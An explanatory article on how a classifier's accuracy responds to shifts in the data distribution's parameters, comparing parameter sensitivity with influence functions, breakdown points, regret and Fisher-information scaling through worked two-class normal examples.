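# Sensitivity of a classifier to the parameters of the data distribution, compared with influence functions and breakdown points

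## What can change when a classifier is tested for robustness?

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as spam or not spam for an email. People usually build classifiers from examples whose classes they already know, and judge them by how often they are right on new inputs. A classifier is robust if it stays right often enough when conditions change. Statisticians, engineers and machine-learning researchers have proposed many measures of robustness, which often disagree because each allows for different changes.

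One measure of a classifier's robustness is its sensitivity, the rate at which its accuracy changes with the parameters of the data distribution, such as the mean or spread of each class. *A Fundamental Performance Limitation for Adversarial Classification* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) defines this measure for problems with two classes.

### Two classes, a distribution and a rule

Suppose each input x is a single number and belongs to either class 0 or class 1. Class 0 makes up a share p₀ of all cases, and class 1 makes up the remaining share p₁. These class frequencies are also called prior probabilities because they give the probability of each class before x is known. The densities f₀ and f₁ describe how inputs vary within class 0 and class 1. The area under a class's density curve over an interval is the probability that an input from that class falls in that interval. The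 class frequencies and the two densities together make up the data distribution.

If the densities have a known general shape, a few numbers, called the distribution parameters θ, determine the whole distribution. Hardt and Recht's machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the example of guessing the sex of abalone, which are marine snails, from the number of rings on the shell. A skewed bell curve with a location, a scale and a skew describes the ring counts of each sex, which makes six parameters, and the proportion of males is a seventh. Al Makdah and colleagues include only the parameters of the two densities in θ and treat the class frequencies as known constants. But class frequencies drift in practice as readily as averages do, so θ should include them whenever a change in them is at issue.

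A decision rule is a function that assigns each input to a class. When the input is a single number, a set of boundary points divides the number line into intervals that the rule assigns alternately to class 0 and class 1. The best rule for the abalone has a single boundary, classifying those with up to eight rings as male and those with nine or more as female.

The accuracy of a rule is the probability of a correct decision. It equals p₀ times the probability that a class-0 input lands in the class-0 stretches, plus the corresponding product for class 1. Accuracy thus depends on two separate sets of numbers, the boundaries y and the distribution parameters θ, and Al Makdah and colleagues write it as A(y; θ).

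Risk is more general than accuracy. A loss function assigns a number to each combination of decision and true class, and risk is the expected loss. Under the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct decision, risk is one minus accuracy. Under other losses, the most accurate rule may not have the smallest risk. Hardt and Recht consider a signal that is present once in a million cases, where a false alarm has a loss of 100, a correct detection has a loss of −1,000,000, and other outcomes have zero loss. A rule that never reports the signal is right 999,999 times in a million, but its risk is zero, and a rule that detects the signal can have negative risk. The rule with the smallest risk reports the signal whenever the input is about a hundred times likelier with the signal than without it, while the most accurate rule requires a ratio of about a million.

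For a known distribution, the most accurate rule chooses, at each x, the class whose prior times density is larger. Hardt and Recht prove this by minimising the expected loss at each x separately, which is possible because the decision at one x does not constrain the decision at another. The expected loss from choosing class 0 is the probability, given x, that the true class is 1, and vice versa. The loss is therefore smallest for the class that is more probable given x, and by Bayes' rule that probability is proportional to prior times density. No other rule, however many boundaries it has, can be more accurate on this distribution, but the guarantee does not extend to any other distribution.

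Many textbooks call this rule the Bayes classifier. Al Makdah and colleagues call it the maximum likelihood classifier with threshold 1. That name can mislead, because other authors use "maximum likelihood" only for the rule that ignores the class frequencies. The boundaries lie where p₀f₀(x) and p₁f₁(x) are equal, which may happen at more than one point. For equally frequent bell-shaped classes with means 0 and 9 and standard deviations 9 and 4, the boundaries are 3.65 and 18.78, because the wider class-0 curve is higher both to the left of 3.65 and to the right of 18.78.

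### A simple example

Suppose the two classes are equally frequent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and that class 0 has mean 0 and class 1 has mean 2. A normal density is a bell-shaped curve centred at the mean μ, with its width set by the standard deviation σ. Its height at x is exp(−(x − μ)²/2σ²)/(σ√(2π)). The cumulative probability Φ(z) is the chance that a value from the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z.

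When the two classes are equally frequent, the best boundary is at 1, halfway between the means, where the two curves cross. A class-0 input falls below 1 with probability Φ(1) = 0.841, and by symmetry a class-1 input falls above 1 with the same probability. The accuracy is therefore 0.841 and the risk under 0–1 loss is 0.159, which no other rule can improve on. Al Makdah and colleagues give the best accuracy for equal frequencies and a common standard deviation as Φ(d/(2σ)), where d is the distance between the means and σ is the standard deviation. All figures for this example are calculated from tables of Φ and are not experimental results.

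### Training data, deployment, inputs and the rule itself

Whether the rule with its boundary at 1 is robust depends partly on what might change. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers attackers who tamper with the training data, the inputs to a finished system, or the model itself. The population that supplies the inputs may also change without any attacker.

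Training contamination is the presence of wrong or foreign examples in the training data. Suppose a learner places the boundary halfway between the average training inputs of the two classes. With plenty of clean data, the boundary is at 1. If 5 percent of the class-0 examples have a faulty reading of 20, the class-0 average rises from 0 to 1, the boundary moves to 1.5, and accuracy falls to 0.812, even though the classifier is used on exactly the kind of data it was designed for.

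In a deployment shift, the distribution changes after the rule is in place, so the training data may have been perfect. If the class-1 mean drops from 2 to 1.5, the accuracy of the fixed boundary at 1 falls to 0.766. If both standard deviations grow from 1 to 1.5, it falls to 0.748. If class 1 shrinks from half of all cases to a tenth, accuracy stays at 0.841 because the rule is equally accurate within each class. But the best rule for the new mix has its boundary at about 2.10 and reaches 0.930, so a fixed rule can fall well short of the best attainable accuracy even when the shift doesn't lower its own.

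Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, distinguish contamination, which happens before the decision, from shift, which happens after it. In their account, this order affects which defence is sensible. A statistician with contaminated data acts after the corruption and can be somewhat optimistic, looking for a plausible clean distribution behind the dirty one. Someone who fears a future shift has to act before it happens, and so prepares for the worst distribution in some range. They also list overfitting, where the sample is too small for the fitted rule to generalise even though the data are uncorrupted and the population hasn't changed. Collecting more data of the same kind helps with overfitting but not with a steady 5 percent of faulty readings.

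A test may also perturb individual inputs. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered images that made classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. In the simple example, an attacker who can move any input by up to 0.5 can push class-0 inputs between 0.5 and 1 across the boundary, as well as class-1 inputs between 1 and 1.5. Accuracy then falls to 0.691.

Al Makdah and colleagues treat such attacks as a form of distribution shift, arguing that an adversary who manipulates the observations effectively changes θ. Whether sensitivity to θ captures an attack on inputs depends on the attack. It does when the attacker moves every class-0 input up by 0.5 and every class-1 input down by 0.5. The classes stay normal, their means move to 0.5 and 1.5, and accuracy falls to 0.691. But an attacker can also reduce accuracy to 0.691 by moving only the correctly classified inputs within 0.5 of the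 boundary, each just far enough to cross it. This moves each class mean by only 0.04. An ordinary shift of the means by 0.04 towards each other would lower accuracy by about 0.01, whereas this attack lowers it by 0.15. The distributions after the attack are also no longer normal, so no choice of means and standard deviations describes them.

Lastly, the rule's own numbers may change. An engineer may round a neural network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to save memory, or an intruder may alter them. In the simple example, the only such number is the boundary.

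"Sensitivity to parameters" can refer to the numbers in the rule or to the numbers that describe the data. The main subject here is the second, where the rule stays fixed and the distribution changes. Blanchet and colleagues use θ for the parameters of the model that the statistician chooses, while Al Makdah and colleagues use it for the parameters of the data distribution. Moving the boundary from 1 to 1.1 lowers accuracy by 0.0012, but moving the class-1 mean from 2 to 1.9 lowers it by 0.0127, about ten times as much. The boundary has the smaller effect because it is at the peak of the accuracy curve, where the curve is flat, whereas the class-1 mean was not chosen to maximise accuracy.

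### Rates of change and points of failure

For any of these perturbations, one can measure how fast performance changes as the perturbation grows from zero, or how large the perturbation must be to cause failure. The first measure is local, since it is the derivative of performance at zero perturbation. The second is global and requires a definition of failure.

If the class-1 mean moves from 2 towards 0 while the boundary stays at 1, accuracy initially falls at a rate of 0.121 per unit. If failure is defined as an accuracy of 0.5, the same as a coin toss, the classifier fails when the mean has moved by 2 and the classes coincide. Extrapolating from the initial rate would predict failure after a move of 2.8.

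| Fall in the class-1 mean | Accuracy predicted from the initial rate | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| 0.5 | 0.781 | 0.766 |
| 1.0 | 0.720 | 0.671 |
| 2.0 | 0.599 | 0.500 |

Frank Hampel developed the influence function, a derivative for statistical estimates, in the 1960s. In *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, Hampel (2005) recalls that he always thought the derivative should come with some indication of how far from the starting point a linear approximation remains useful. The breakdown point was the simplest such indication he could think of. His rule of thumb is that linear extrapolation is very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still quite usable somewhat beyond half of it.

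That rule is about estimates, which can grow without limit. Because accuracy must stay between 0 and 1, there is no strong reason to expect the rule to hold for classifiers. In the simple example, it holds only roughly at best. The initial rate understates the loss of accuracy by about 20 percent a quarter of the way to failure, and by nearly 30 percent at the halfway mark.

The gap between the loss predicted by the derivative and the actual loss can be much wider. Suppose both class means rise by the same amount. A small rise causes almost no loss of accuracy, and the derivative at zero is zero, because raising both means has the same effect as lowering the boundary from the position where accuracy peaks. The rule would therefore seem perfectly robust to this shift if judged by the derivative alone, but a rise of 2 reduces its accuracy to 0.579.

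The influence function and the breakdown point both measure the effect of contaminated training data. The influence function is a local measure, the rate at which an estimate changes when a vanishing share of the data moves to one point. The breakdown point is the smallest share of contaminated data that can make an estimate arbitrarily bad, which makes it a global measure. Parameter sensitivity is a local measure of the effect of changes at deployment. It gives the rate at which a fixed classifier's accuracy changes as the parameters of the data distribution shift.

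## How is sensitivity to the distribution's parameters defined?

If the boundaries y stay fixed, accuracy has one partial derivative for each distribution parameter. Al Makdah and colleagues define the sensitivity S as the largest of these derivatives in absolute value:

S(y; θ) = maxᵢ |∂A(y; θ)/∂θᵢ|

If S is 0.03, moving the most influential parameter by 0.1 changes accuracy by about 0.003, and moving any other parameter as far changes it by about that much or less. The sign of the derivative doesn't matter because a parameter can usually move either way. If raising a mean improves accuracy, lowering it by the same small amount reduces accuracy by about as much.

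### The derivatives for normal classes

An input from a normal class with mean μ and standard deviation σ falls below a boundary y with probability Φ((y − μ)/σ). If the mean rises slightly, the density curve shifts to the right, and this probability falls by about the size of the shift times the height of the curve at y. The derivative of the probability with respect to μ is therefore −f(y), where f is the density.

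If σ grows instead, each input moves away from the mean in proportion to how far away it already is. An input at y is z = (y − μ)/σ standard deviations from the mean, so it moves by z times the growth in σ, and the derivative is −z·f(y). In both cases only the density at the boundary matters, because inputs far from any boundary stay on the same side when they move.

A rule with a single boundary, which assigns everything below y to class 0, has four derivatives:

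- ∂A/∂μ₀ = −p₀f₀(y)
- ∂A/∂σ₀ = −p₀z₀f₀(y)
- ∂A/∂μ₁ = p₁f₁(y)
- ∂A/∂σ₁ = p₁z₁f₁(y)

z₀ and z₁ are the positions of the boundary relative to each class mean, measured in standard deviations. In the simple example, with means 0 and 2 and the boundary at 1, both densities at the boundary are 0.242 and the boundary is one standard deviation from each mean. All four derivatives therefore have the same size, 0.121, which is also the value of S.

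Suppose instead that there are two boundaries, y₁ and y₂, with class 1 between them. Each derivative now has one term for each boundary:

- ∂A/∂μ₀ = p₀[f₀(y₂) − f₀(y₁)]
- ∂A/∂σ₀ = p₀[z₀(y₂)f₀(y₂) − z₀(y₁)f₀(y₁)]
- ∂A/∂μ₁ = p₁[f₁(y₁) − f₁(y₂)]
- ∂A/∂σ₁ = p₁[z₁(y₁)f₁(y₁) − z₁(y₂)f₁(y₂)]

When the mean of class 1 moves, some of its inputs leave the middle interval at one end while others enter at the other, so the two terms partly cancel. When class 1 spreads out around a mean inside the interval, inputs leave at both ends and the two terms add up. A rule of this kind can therefore be much more sensitive to the spread of class 1 than to its mean.

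### Two rules for the same classes

Al Makdah and colleagues illustrate the definition with two equally frequent classes. Class 0 has mean 0 and standard deviation 9, and class 1 has mean 9 and standard deviation 4. Rule 1, the most accurate rule, chooses class 1 between 3.65 and 18.78. Rule 2 chooses class 1 whenever class 1's density is at least 0.46 times class 0's, which widens the interval to between 1.83 and 20.60. The paper gives the boundaries, the accuracies and S, and the other figures in the table follow from the formulas above.

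| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.7891 | 0.7766 |
| Derivative with respect to the class-0 mean | −0.0179 | −0.0201 |
| Derivative with respect to the class-0 standard deviation | −0.0030 | −0.0007 |
| Derivative with respect to the class-1 mean | 0.0179 | 0.0093 |
| Derivative with respect to the class-1 standard deviation | −0.0334 | −0.0201 |
| Sensitivity S (largest component) | 0.0334 | 0.0201 |
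| Euclidean length of the four derivatives | 0.0420 | 0.0299 |

Rule 2 is about 1.25 percentage points less accurate than rule 1 and 40 percent less sensitive. Its sensitivity is lower because its boundaries are further out in the tails of class 1, where there are fewer class-1 inputs. However, it is slightly more sensitive than rule 1 to a change in the class-0 mean. For rule 2, the derivatives with respect to the class-0 mean and the class-1 standard deviation are almost equal in size. Lowering the threshold slightly below 0.46 would therefore make the class-0 mean the most influential parameter, and S would rise again. The same paper has a theorem on whether the most accurate rule is always more sensitive than its neighbours.

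If θ also includes the class frequencies, the derivative of accuracy with respect to p₁, with p₀ = 1 − p₁, is the accuracy within class 1 minus the accuracy within class 0. Rule 1 is right for 90.2 percent of class-1 inputs and 67.6 percent of class-0 inputs, so its derivative is 0.226. For rule 2 the percentages are 96.2 and 59.2, and the derivative is 0.370. Rule 2 is therefore more sensitive to the class frequencies than rule 1. However, a one-unit change in a frequency is hardly comparable with a one-unit change in a mean.

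### Largest component or Euclidean length

Al Makdah and colleagues also consider a variant that replaces the largest component with the Euclidean length of the list of derivatives, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The largest component gives the worst rate of loss that an attacker, or chance, can cause by moving only one parameter. The Euclidean length gives the worst rate when all the parameters can move together, with the straight-line distance moved in parameter space held fixed.

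Neither the largest component nor the Euclidean length describes an attacker who can change every parameter by up to the same amount at once. In that case the losses add up, and the worst rate is the sum of the absolute derivatives, which is 0.072 for rule 1 and 0.050 for rule 2. Rule 2 is less sensitive than rule 1 on all three measures, by 40 percent for the largest component, 29 percent for the Euclidean length and about 30 percent for the sum.

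The Euclidean length is also preferable because it is smooth except where every derivative is zero. The largest component has a kink wherever two derivatives tie for the largest size, as they do in the simple example and very nearly do for rule 2. Arguments that use calculus to study how S changes with the boundaries fail at these kinks.

The signs are also worth keeping because together they show which small change would reduce accuracy the most. For rule 1, accuracy falls when the class-0 mean rises, the class-1 mean falls, or the spread of either class increases.

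### How well the derivatives predict an attack

Al Makdah and colleagues simulated two attacks on the distribution to see whether lower sensitivity helps in practice. The first attack changed only the standard deviation of class 1, raising it from 4 to 7. The second changed all four parameters, each in the direction that harms rule 1. It raised the class-0 mean by 1 and the class-0 standard deviation by 2, lowered the class-1 mean by 2, and raised the class-1 standard deviation by 1.5. For each attack, they drew 10,000 observations from the altered distribution, counted the correct decisions, and averaged the result over 100 repetitions.

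A linear prediction of a rule's accuracy is its original accuracy plus the sum of each derivative times the change in the corresponding parameter. For rule 1 and the attack on the spread of class 1, this gives 0.7891 − 3 × 0.0334, or 0.689.

| Attack | Rule | Linear prediction | Simulated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-1 standard deviation only | Rule 1 | 0.689 | 0.6857 |
| Class-1 standard deviation only | Rule 2 | 0.716 | 0.6947 |
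| All four parameters | Rule 1 | 0.679 | 0.6808 |
| All four parameters | Rule 2 | 0.706 | 0.6939 |

Rule 2 did better in both attacks, as we would expect from its lower sensitivity. The simulation adds little to the theory, because the accuracy formula gives the same four figures to within 0.001 without drawing any observations. Both attacks are also large, and the authors chose them, so we can't infer from them how often rule 2 would do better.

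The linear predictions are close for rule 1 but too optimistic for rule 2. They give rule 2 a lead of 0.027 in each attack, while its lead in the simulations was 0.009 in one and 0.013 in the other. This is because rule 2's derivative grows as class 1 spreads out. Few class-1 inputs are near rule 2's boundaries at first, but more reach them as the spread increases, so each further increase does more damage. By the time the standard deviation reaches 7, rule 2's derivative has grown from 0.020 to 0.029 and rule 1's has fallen from 0.033 to 0.031, which makes the two rules almost equally sensitive.

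For smaller shifts, rule 1 is more accurate. It starts with the higher accuracy and stays ahead until the standard deviation of class 1 reaches about 5.2, so it is the better choice for someone who expects that standard deviation to stay below 5, despite its higher S. The choice between the rules therefore depends on their starting accuracy and the size of the expected shift as well as their sensitivity.

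### Three derivatives that are easy to confuse

The definition uses the *fixed-rule derivative*, ∂A/∂θ with y held constant. The *re-optimised derivative* is the rate at which the best attainable accuracy changes with θ, when the best boundaries are chosen again for each value of θ. The *boundary derivative*, ∂A/∂y, is the rate at which accuracy changes when the boundary moves and the distribution stays the same.

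Let y*(θ) be the best boundary for θ. By the chain rule,

d/dθ A(y*(θ); θ) = ∂A/∂θ + (∂A/∂y)(dy*/dθ)

The most accurate rule puts the boundary where accuracy peaks, so ∂A/∂y is zero and the last term disappears. The fixed-rule derivative and the re-optimised derivative are therefore equal at that point, a result economists call the envelope theorem. On a graph of accuracy against θ, each fixed rule has its own curve, and the curve of best attainable accuracy runs along the top of them all, touching each one without crossing it. If the curves are smooth, they have the same slope where they touch.

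The equality doesn't hold for other rules. Rule 2's accuracy rises by about 0.012 for each unit the lower boundary moves up, so the boundary derivative isn't zero. As class 1 spreads out, rule 2 loses accuracy at a rate of 0.020, while the best attainable accuracy falls at a rate of 0.033.

In the preprint of their paper, Al Makdah and colleagues rely on the equality without mentioning it. They calculate the sensitivity for two equally frequent normal classes with a common standard deviation by differentiating Φ(d/(2σ)), where d is the distance between the means. This is the accuracy of a re-optimised rule, although their definition requires a fixed one. The result is still right in principle, because the rule in question is the most accurate one. (The printed formula has an error in the exponent, which should be −d²/(8σ²) and not −d²/2.)

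They do the same for two exponential distributions, a common model of waiting times. With rates of 1 and 2, the best boundary is at 0.693 and the accuracy is 0.625. The derivative of the accuracy with respect to the higher rate is 0.087 whether or not the boundary adjusts.

The equality limits what we can learn from S about the most accurate rule. Suppose the class-0 mean in the simple example rises from 0 to 0.5. With the boundary still at 1, accuracy falls from 0.841 to 0.766. Moving the boundary to its new best position, 1.25, raises accuracy only to 0.773. About nine tenths of the loss is unavoidable because the classes now overlap more.

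For the most accurate rule, then, S mostly measures how quickly the problem becomes harder. The normal formula also shows this across problems. With a standard deviation of 1, the best accuracy is 0.841 and S is 0.121 when the means are 2 apart, while the best accuracy is 0.933 and S is 0.065 when they are 3 apart. The preprint proves that, for such classes, sensitivity at the most accurate rule falls as the attainable accuracy rises. The improvement comes entirely from better-separated classes, since each case uses the best available rule.

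### Regret

To find out how much of a loss is due to the rule, one can compare the rule with the best rule for the new distribution. The difference is the regret:

regret(y; θ) = A(y*(θ); θ) − A(y; θ)

Leonard Savage introduced regret in 1951 because Abraham Wald's advice to judge decisions by their worst-case performance seemed too conservative, according to *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026). *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) applies the idea to classifiers and other predictors that face a changed distribution. It measures regret against the best rule in a chosen class, which may not include the best rule overall. In the example with means 0 and 9, the best single-boundary rule has an accuracy of 0.783. Its regret is zero relative to single-boundary rules and 0.006 relative to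 all rules.

For the most accurate rule, regret and its derivative both start at zero, the latter because the fixed-rule and re-optimised derivatives cancel. The leading term is therefore quadratic and equals half the curvature of the accuracy curve at its peak times the squared distance between the old boundary and the new best one. In the simple example, the curvature is 0.242 and a rise of t in the class-0 mean moves the best boundary by t/2, so regret is about 0.03t².

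| Rise in the class-0 mean | Accuracy with the boundary at 1 | Best attainable accuracy | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8286 | 0.8289 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 0.766 | 0.773 | 0.007 |
| 1.0 | 0.671 | 0.691 | 0.021 |
| 1.5 | 0.575 | 0.599 | 0.024 |
| 2.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

Regret can rank shifts in the opposite order from lost accuracy. If both class means rise by 0.5, the fixed rule's accuracy falls by 0.029, less than half of the drop when the class-0 mean rises alone. Because the classes are as far apart as before, a new boundary would recover all of the lost accuracy, so the regret is also 0.029. That is about four times the regret when only the class-0 mean rises.

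The last row of the table shows the opposite problem. When the two classes coincide, the rule is no more accurate than a coin toss, yet its regret is zero because no other rule does better. A user who needs reliable decisions still has to know the accuracy, so regret can supplement it but can't replace it.

### Regret when the class frequencies change

Regret is easiest to picture when the parameter is the frequency of one class. *Quantization of Prior Probabilities for Hypothesis Testing* (Varshney and Varshney, 2008) plots risk against this frequency. A fixed rule has a fixed error rate within each class, and its risk is the average of these rates weighted by the class frequencies, so its graph is a straight line. The smallest attainable risk forms an arch that is zero at both ends, where only one class occurs. The line touches the arch at the frequency for which the rule is best, and regret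 at any other frequency is the gap between them.

In the simple example, the line is horizontal at 0.159 and touches the arch at its top, so sensitivity to the class frequency is zero. But regret is 0.005 if class 1 falls from 50 to 40 percent of cases, 0.020 if it falls to 30 percent, and 0.089 if it falls to 10 percent. Doubling the shift from 10 to 20 percentage points roughly quadruples the regret, as the quadratic rule predicts.

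Varshney and Varshney use this to study decision makers who can remember only a few categories. Their example is a referee who knows that some players foul more often than others but sorts them all into a handful of types, each with one assumed frequency. The referee's average regret falls as the number of types grows. Once there are many types, it falls roughly with the square of their number, so that doubling the types cuts it to about a quarter. *Optimal Grouping for Group Minimax Hypothesis Testing* (2013) extends the geometry to any number of classes. The line becomes a flat surface that touches the curved surface of smallest attainable risk, and regret is again the gap:

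regret = J(a) + (p − a)·∇J(a) − J(p)

Here J is the smallest attainable risk, p is the list of true class frequencies, and a is the list the rule was designed for.

### Quadratic growth beyond two normal classes

The quadratic behaviour also occurs outside normal classes. Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, consider every distribution within a given distance of a starting one, measured by how far the data must move to turn one distribution into the other. They prove that if the loss is smooth enough and there is a single best decision, the smallest achievable worst-case regret has no linear term in that distance. The 0–1 loss jumps at a boundary, so the theorem does not cover it. In the normal examples, regret is quadratic because the densities are smooth.

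Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, study least-squares regression, which predicts a number rather than a class. If an adversary can move the data by a root-mean-square distance of up to ε, the smallest achievable worst-case regret is κε² for small ε, and they derive κ exactly. For a line through the origin with one input and one output, κ is 1 plus the squared slope plus the ratio of the mean squared residual to the mean squared input. Regret therefore grows faster with ε when the line is steep or the data are noisy.

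This coefficient is a local measure, so like any derivative, it may not describe the effect of larger shifts. For very small shifts, Nietert and Kuhn show that ordinary least squares achieves the quadratic rate up to a constant factor. At any fixed size of shift, though, its regret can be arbitrarily large even when κ is small. This happens when the learner sees the shifted data and those data determine the fitted line poorly.

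### Measuring a rule by regret and choosing one by it

Regret also changes how the two simulated attacks should be interpreted. After the attack on the spread of class 1, the best attainable accuracy is 0.718, so rule 1 has a regret of 0.031 and rule 2 has a regret of 0.023. Nearly all of rule 1's regret comes from its upper boundary. Before the attack, inputs above 18.78 were more likely to belong to class 0, but after class 1 spreads out, most of them belong to class 1.

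After the attack on all four parameters, the best attainable accuracy is 0.701. Rule 1's accuracy has fallen by 0.109, but 0.088 of that was unavoidable, and its regret is about 0.02. Rule 2's regret is 0.007, down from 0.0125 before the attack, because this attack happened to move the best boundaries closer to rule 2's.

A more ambitious use of regret is to choose the rule with the smallest worst-case regret over a range of possible distributions. The usual alternative, distributionally robust optimization (DRO), chooses the rule with the smallest worst-case risk. Agarwal and Zhang construct a case in which DRO chooses badly. The task is to estimate a mean under squared loss, and the only permitted estimates are 0.3 and 0.6. The observation is always 0.1 under one distribution, and 0 or 1 with equal probability under the other.

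The coin-toss distribution adds noise of 0.25 to the risk of any estimate, which dominates the worst case. The worst-case risk is 0.29 for the estimate 0.3 and 0.26 for the estimate 0.6, so DRO chooses 0.6. But if the observation is always 0.1, the estimate 0.6 has a regret of 0.21, while the regret of 0.3 never exceeds 0.03.

The same paper has an example that favours DRO. Under two distributions, the first rule has risks of 0.5 and 0.9, the second has risks of just over 0.5 and exactly 0.4, and the third has risks of 0 and 1. Regret under the first distribution is measured against the third rule, which has the lowest risk there. Minimising the largest regret selects the first rule, because it is very slightly better than the second under the first distribution, where both have their largest regret. Most people would surely prefer the second rule, whose risk is only slightly higher under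 the first distribution and less than half as high under the second.

Kurtz and van Parys object more broadly that a decision chosen for its small regret can offer less protection in the worst case than one that ignores uncertainty, because it gives up safety to keep up with what would have been possible in favourable conditions. Fiechtner and Blanchet reply that this can be reasonable when the possible gains outweigh the possible losses. For example, a newsvendor who buys papers for 0.10 and sells them for 2 loses little by ordering too many and a lot by ordering too few. Giving this weight to favourable conditions seems sensible for the newsvendor, but much less so where a single bad outcome would be intolerable.

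All the figures above use what Fiechtner and Blanchet call ex-ante regret, which compares a rule with the best rule for the distribution. Ex-post regret compares it with the best decision for each case, made knowing the outcome. For a classifier under 0–1 loss, those decisions are always correct, so ex-post regret equals the error rate, which doesn't separate errors due to a poor rule from errors due to a hard problem.

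Ex-ante regret preserves the distinction, but computing it requires knowing the best attainable accuracy under the new distribution. Deriving that accuracy takes a few lines of algebra for two normal curves, but nobody knows it for photographs or medical records. In those cases, training a new classifier gives only a lower bound on the regret, equal to the improvement in accuracy it achieves.

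## Does the value depend on how the shift is described and measured?

S treats a one-unit change in each parameter as equally serious. Its value therefore depends on the choice of units and on whether the spread of a class is described by its standard deviation or its variance, even though these conventions don't affect the data or the rule.

### The order of the two rules can reverse

The variance is the square of the standard deviation σ, so the derivative with respect to the variance is the derivative with respect to σ divided by 2σ. For class 1 in the example with means 0 and 9, σ is 4 and the divisor is 8. Rule 1's largest derivative therefore falls from 0.0334 to 0.0042, which leaves the two means as its most influential parameters, at 0.0179 each. Rule 1 is now less sensitive than Rule 2, whose derivative with respect to the class-0 mean is still 0.0201.

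Changing the units of x can reverse the order again. If we convert x from millimetres to centimetres, the derivatives with respect to the means grow tenfold and those with respect to the variances grow a hundredfold.

| How θ describes the spread | S for rule 1 | S for rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.0334 | 0.0201 |
| Variance | 0.0179 | 0.0201 |
| Variance, with x in units ten times as large | 0.418 | 0.251 |

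These and the other figures for the two rules below are calculated from the normal formulas. If θ contains standard deviations, changing the units multiplies every derivative by the same factor, which changes their values but keeps their order.

Rule 1 also withstands some real shifts better than rule 2. If the class-0 mean rises from 0 to 3 and nothing else changes, rule 1's accuracy falls to 0.735 and rule 2's to 0.718. Both attacks that Al Makdah and colleagues simulated widened class 1, the change that hurts rule 1 most. An attack on the class-0 mean alone would have favoured rule 1.

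### The derivative as a covariance

Rewriting the derivative of the risk helps compare parameters on a common scale. A rule's risk is the average of its loss ℓ. Changing θ changes the density of cases but not the loss on any given case. The derivative of a density is the density times the derivative of its logarithm, which statisticians call the score, s. The derivative of the risk is therefore the average of the product ℓs.

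The score itself averages to zero, because the total probability is 1 for every θ and so its derivative is zero. The average of a product is a covariance when one of the factors has mean zero, which gives

∂R/∂θ = Cov(ℓ, s)

Risk rises with θ if the rule's mistakes tend to be cases that become more common as θ rises. In the simple example, with means 0 and 2 and a boundary at 1, the score for the class-1 mean is x − 2 for class-1 inputs and zero for class-0 inputs. The misclassified class-1 inputs, those below 1, make up 7.93 percent of all cases. Their average value is 0.475, so their average score is −1.525. Multiplying this score by 0.0793 gives −0.121, the same size as the derivative found earlier from the height of the curve at the boundary.

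The identity requires the density to vary smoothly with θ and the range of possible inputs not to depend on θ. The loss and the rule need not be smooth, so the identity holds for 0–1 loss and for rules with thousands of inputs whose boundaries nobody could write down.

### Scaling by Fisher information

The Fisher information of a parameter is the variance of its score. If it is large, even a small change in the parameter makes the data noticeably different. For a normally distributed class with standard deviation σ that makes up a share p of all cases, the information is p/σ² for the mean and 2p/σ² for the standard deviation. Moving the class-0 mean by one unit is hard to notice because that class has a standard deviation of 9. The same move in class 1, whose standard deviation is 4, is about twice as large when measured in standard deviations.

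With several parameters, the Fisher information is a matrix I that contains the covariances between the scores. Let g be the list of derivatives of accuracy, and let h be a small shift in the parameters. The shift changes accuracy by gᵀh, the sum of each derivative times the corresponding shift, and its size in terms of information is √(hᵀIh). The largest change in accuracy per unit of this size is

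S_F = √(gᵀI⁻¹g)

For two normal classes, the four scores are uncorrelated, so S_F is simpler to compute. It equals the Euclidean length of the vector of derivatives, each divided by the square root of its parameter's Fisher information.

| Scaled derivative, absolute value | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Class-0 mean | 0.228 | 0.256 |
| Class-0 standard deviation | 0.027 | 0.006 |
| Class-1 mean | 0.101 | 0.052 |
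| Class-1 standard deviation | 0.134 | 0.080 |
| S_F, four parameters | 0.284 | 0.273 |
| S_F, class frequencies included | 0.306 | 0.330 |

S_F no longer depends on how the shift is described. Replacing σ by the variance divides the derivative by 2σ and the information by 4σ², and the two changes cancel. They also cancel for any other smooth relabelling of the parameters, including a change of units.

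Rule 2's advantage shrinks from 40 percent under S to 4 percent. The class-0 mean is now the most influential parameter for both rules, whereas under S the class-1 standard deviation was the most influential for rule 1.

Fisher scaling also lets us include the class frequencies. Their Fisher information is 1/(p₀p₁), which is 4 for equally frequent classes, so we divide the earlier derivatives of 0.226 and 0.370 by √4 = 2. With the class frequencies included, rule 2 becomes the more sensitive rule. Fisher scaling removes the dependence on how we parameterize the distribution, but we still have to choose which parameters can change.

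### An upper limit on S_F

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. Applied to the covariance identity, it limits the change in risk from a shift h to the standard deviation of the loss times √(hᵀIh), which is the standard deviation of the combined score. Dividing by √(hᵀIh) gives

S_F ≤ SD(ℓ)

Under 0–1 loss, the loss of a rule with risk r has standard deviation √(r(1 − r)), which is 0.408 for rule 1 and 0.417 for rule 2. S_F is about 70 percent of the limit for rule 1 and 66 percent for rule 2.

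The same inequality is useful to engineers, because the threshold that defines failure may change as a design develops. *An information upper bound for probability sensitivity* (2022) proves that Fisher information limits the sensitivity of a failure probability whatever the threshold. For classifiers, the standard deviation of the 0–1 loss is never more than a half, so no derivative of the error rate can exceed half the square root of the parameter's Fisher information. For the class-0 mean, this gives a limit of 0.039 for every possible rule. The limit is loose, since no rule's derivative exceeds 0.022.

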